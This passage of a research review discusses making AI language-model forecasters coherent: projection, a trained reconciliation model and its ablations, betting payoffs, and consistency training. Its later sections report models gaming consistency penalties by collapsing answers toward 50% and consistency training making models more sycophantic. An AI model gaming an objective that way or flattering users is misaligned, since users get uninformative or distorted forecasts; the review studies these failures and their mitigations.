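A second analysis of 1,770 sets found an overall fall of 0.018, which is larger than the fall for any single relation in the table, so the two analyses probably scored the forecasts on different scales. In the second analysis, the most incoherent quarter of the sets improved by 0.054 and the next quarter by 0.012, while the rest did not measurably improve. Using one model for every question in a set gave a gain of 0.017, almost the same as repairing the mixture. Projection thus seems to have undone the damage from mixing models, without making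 the result clearly better than one model's forecasts.

Kotawala also asked whether the repair would help someone betting on the forecasts. In the simplest version, the bettor divides a stake among the events in proportion to their stated probabilities. The payoff is the natural logarithm of the share placed on the event that happens, measured in nats. On the 1,252 sets in which exactly one event happened, projection raised the average payoff by 0.168 nats, enough to multiply the bettor's money by about 1.18. Averaged over all 1,770 sets, with the others counted as zero, the gain was 0.115 nats. Under two other betting rules, the bettor makes the forecasts coherent before placing any money. Projection then gained only 0.006 nats on the same sets where exactly one event happened, and the confidence interval included zero.

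Even the larger figure may be a poor measure of the harm done by incoherence. The simple bettor divides the whole stake in proportion to the stated probabilities, which in a partition already rescales the forecasts into a coherent set. Projection replaces that set with another coherent one. With the three candidates above, it raises the favourite's share from 57% to 60% and cuts the outsider's to zero. Partitions gained 0.60 nats on average and account for nearly half of the total gain, so betting more on favourites could explain much of the benefit. With four stronger models, the gain on partitions was 0.107 nats and could have been due to chance.

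Projection takes about a millisecond per partition and needs no further model call. When Kotawala had another language model adjust the answers for 100 partitions, the average distance from coherence fell from 0.214 to 0.028, but seven partitions became less coherent. The average distance rose slightly when the models had web search results. The comparison favours projection because it received the exact list of rules, while the models had to infer them from the text.

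### Reading the reasoning behind each forecast

Projection treats all the answers in a set as equally reliable. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the example of a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Projection changes both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and projection makes it worse, although the total squared error still falls. The forecaster's reasoning might help identify which answer is more reliable, which is impossible to tell from the numbers alone.

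Their method has three stages. First, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a *cluster* of related questions for each forecasting question: its negation, a series of nested events such as rising vote margins, and, for some questions, the other outcomes of a partition. A second model checks the logic. The researchers reviewed 150 of the approved clusters by hand and found no mistakes. The average cluster has about seven questions.

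GPT-5.1 then forecasts every question separately, using a search tool limited to articles published before the question's release. For each question, it gives a probability, a short explanation, up to five reasons on each side, and a list of uncertainties.

In the last stage, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters reads the whole cluster, with all the probabilities and reasoning, and gives a new forecast for each question. The researchers used a first-token readout and trained the model to keep down the sum of three quantities, with roughly equal weights:

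- the squared error on original questions with known outcomes
- a penalty for breaking the negation, partition and nesting rules
- the squared distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts

The training questions came from ForecastBench and had all resolved before March 2026. The test used 1,587 questions released between 10 May and 5 July 2026, of which 243 came from prediction markets and 1,344 from datasets such as economic statistics. Each group counted for half of every score.

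| Measure | GPT-5.1 | After reconciliation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.152 | 0.138 | −9.3% |
| Average squared gap, negation | 0.047 | 0.005 | −89% |
| Average squared gap, partition | 0.224 | 0.022 | −90% |
| Violations of nesting | 0.019 | 0.003 | −83% |

The results are averages over three training runs, and the improvement in accuracy is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). The p-value may be somewhat too low, because the test treats versions of the same dataset question with different deadlines as independent. The forecasts also remain somewhat incoherent. The squared partition gap of 0.022 means that a partition's probabilities typically sum to about 0.15 away from 1, down from 0.47.

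Yuan and Alur work at Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of an investment firm that has built its own AI forecaster. The other two researchers are at MIT. Bridgewater has an interest in methods like this one working, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Where the gain came from

Yuan and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones and removed parts of it one at a time. The table shows changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts.

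| Method | Brier score | Negation and partition violations | Nesting violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the incoherence penalty in training | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| With ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Plain average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| With GPT-5.1 in place of the trained model | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
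| Projection alone | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the numbers coherent, without the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Most of the gain in accuracy did not depend on making the forecasts coherent. Dropping the penalty for incoherence left accuracy as good as before, and so did replacing the related questions with repeated runs of the same one. Removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain. In the last row, GPT-5.1 made every cluster perfectly coherent, but the forecasts became less accurate. These forecasts and the ones produced by projection satisfied all the same rules, yet their Brier scores differed by almost 7% of the original score.

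The gain most likely comes from extra evidence. Each GPT-5.1 run does its own searches and finds its own arguments, and the final model can use all of them. A plain average of ten runs also draws on that evidence, and its accuracy was not significantly different from the full method's (p = 0.21). Yuan and colleagues correctly conclude that their method needs all three ingredients to improve both coherence and accuracy, but the related questions and the penalty mainly improved coherence. They did not test a trained model given the reasoning from only one run, which would have separated the benefit of training from that of extra evidence.

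The published averages also show what repairing only the negation pairs would have done. GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on the negated ones. Projection gives both questions in a pair the same score, which equals the average of their original scores minus a quarter of the squared gap. On average, that is 0.164 minus 0.012, or 0.152, so projection would have left the original forecasts no more accurate. GPT-5.1's worse answers to the negated questions cancelled the benefit of averaging, and the 2.8% gain from full projection presumably came from the partitions and nested questions.

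The ten-run average also shows how much of the incoherence was random. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine tenths of the random part of a squared gap and none of the steady part. The squared negation gap fell by 76%, so about 85% of it was random. The squared partition gap fell by only 21%, so about 24% of it was random. Averaging repeated runs would therefore repair most of this forecaster's negation errors but few of its partition errors. Averaging did much less for GPT-OSS-120B on stock returns, where the model had no search results to vary between runs.

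Averaging ten runs of every question and then projecting the averages would give perfectly coherent forecasts that might be nearly as accurate as the full method's, but it would need about 72 GPT-5.1 forecasts for a typical cluster instead of seven. Yuan and colleagues do not compare this combination of two simple methods with the others.

### Training a model to be coherent

Repairing forecasts after the fact requires the related questions every time somebody asks for a forecast, whereas a model that had learned to be coherent would not need them. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews proposes using the profit per unit stake as a penalty during training. Developers can compute this penalty without knowing outcomes, so they could generate as many training questions as they liked.

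This penalty applies to any incoherence among the answers, including kinds that negation checks alone would miss. Andrews recommends including several wordings of each event so that the penalty also covers framing effects. He also recommends giving the model one fixed role within each set, since two different roles might reasonably hold different views. The paper presents no training results. Andrews and Sarkar add that the linear program gives an exact reward for a whole set of answers, which may be less noisy than a reward from another trained model.

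Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that developers should train models for consistency. Standard training scores one answer at a time, and a contradiction between two answers is invisible to it. They describe three ways to add consistency to an existing training objective:

- Allow only versions of the model that satisfy the rule.
- Subtract a penalty for breaking the rule, with a weight that sets its importance.
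- Find the closest set of answers that satisfies the rule and train the model towards it.

Paleka and colleagues suggest something like the third approach, which would train a model on the output of several rounds of ArbitrageForecaster.

Dragonevskiy gives a mathematical reason why more of the usual training may not remove incoherence. For example, training text might come from two groups of writers, one that always asserts a claim and one that always denies it. Suppose a reader can correctly guess the group from the writing style 80% of the time. A model that perfectly predicts this text will give the claim a probability of 80% when the question is in the first group's style and 20% when it is in the second's. Both answers are correct predictions of the text, but they are incoherent as forecasts about the world, and more text of the same kind would not change them. The argument covers models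 trained only to predict text, and the further training that chatbots receive could reduce the problem.

Training for accuracy can improve coherence by itself. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that it also did better on the consistency checks of Paleka and colleagues. Similarly, the Bridgewater method halved negation and partition violations even without its penalty for incoherence. The evidence that training for coherence improves accuracy is much weaker.

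### Passing by answering 50%

Training can make a model more coherent without teaching it anything about the world. For example, moving every answer halfway to 50% halves every negation gap and every difference between paraphrases. Answers of 0.9 and 0.3 to a question and its negation become 0.7 and 0.4, so their sum falls from 1.2 to 1.1. Moving every answer all the way to 50% removes these inconsistencies entirely. Because this shortcut doesn't require identifying which questions are related, training may produce it more easily than a consistent view of events.

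Dragonevskiy trained small language models against Dutch books, which cut the profit from negation pairs by a factor of about 100. The models also improved on a more complex kind of check not used in training. But half of the training runs collapsed into uninformative answers. Adding a term that rewarded calibration prevented the collapse without reducing the models' accuracy on their task.

Pres and colleagues expect such shortcuts and recommend two protections. Developers can combine consistency training with ordinary objectives that reward useful, specific answers, or add it at the end of training while limiting how far the model drifts from its earlier behaviour. The Bridgewater method does both, by scoring forecasts against outcomes and penalising distance from GPT-5.1's answers. Answering 50% to every question would have eliminated the average squared negation gap of 0.047 but raised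 the Brier score by 0.098.

A wider mix of checks also helps, since a partition check with three or more outcomes immediately exposes a forecaster that always answers 50%. Paleka and colleagues propose choosing a few checks at random for each question to limit computation, and having a second model search for questions on which the forecaster is likely to give inconsistent forecasts. Andrews makes a similar suggestion. But no collection of coherence checks can rule out every uninformative forecaster, such as one that treats all the outcomes in a partition as equally likely. Detecting such forecasters requires knowing how the questions resolved or having some other outside standard, so developers can't rely entirely on questions without known answers.

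A penalty for contradictions can also make a model's answers agree with each other by spreading an existing error to all of them. Dragonevskiy found that a 7-billion-parameter model had almost no measurable incoherence but was nearly certain about most items. Pres and colleagues cite experiments in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user.
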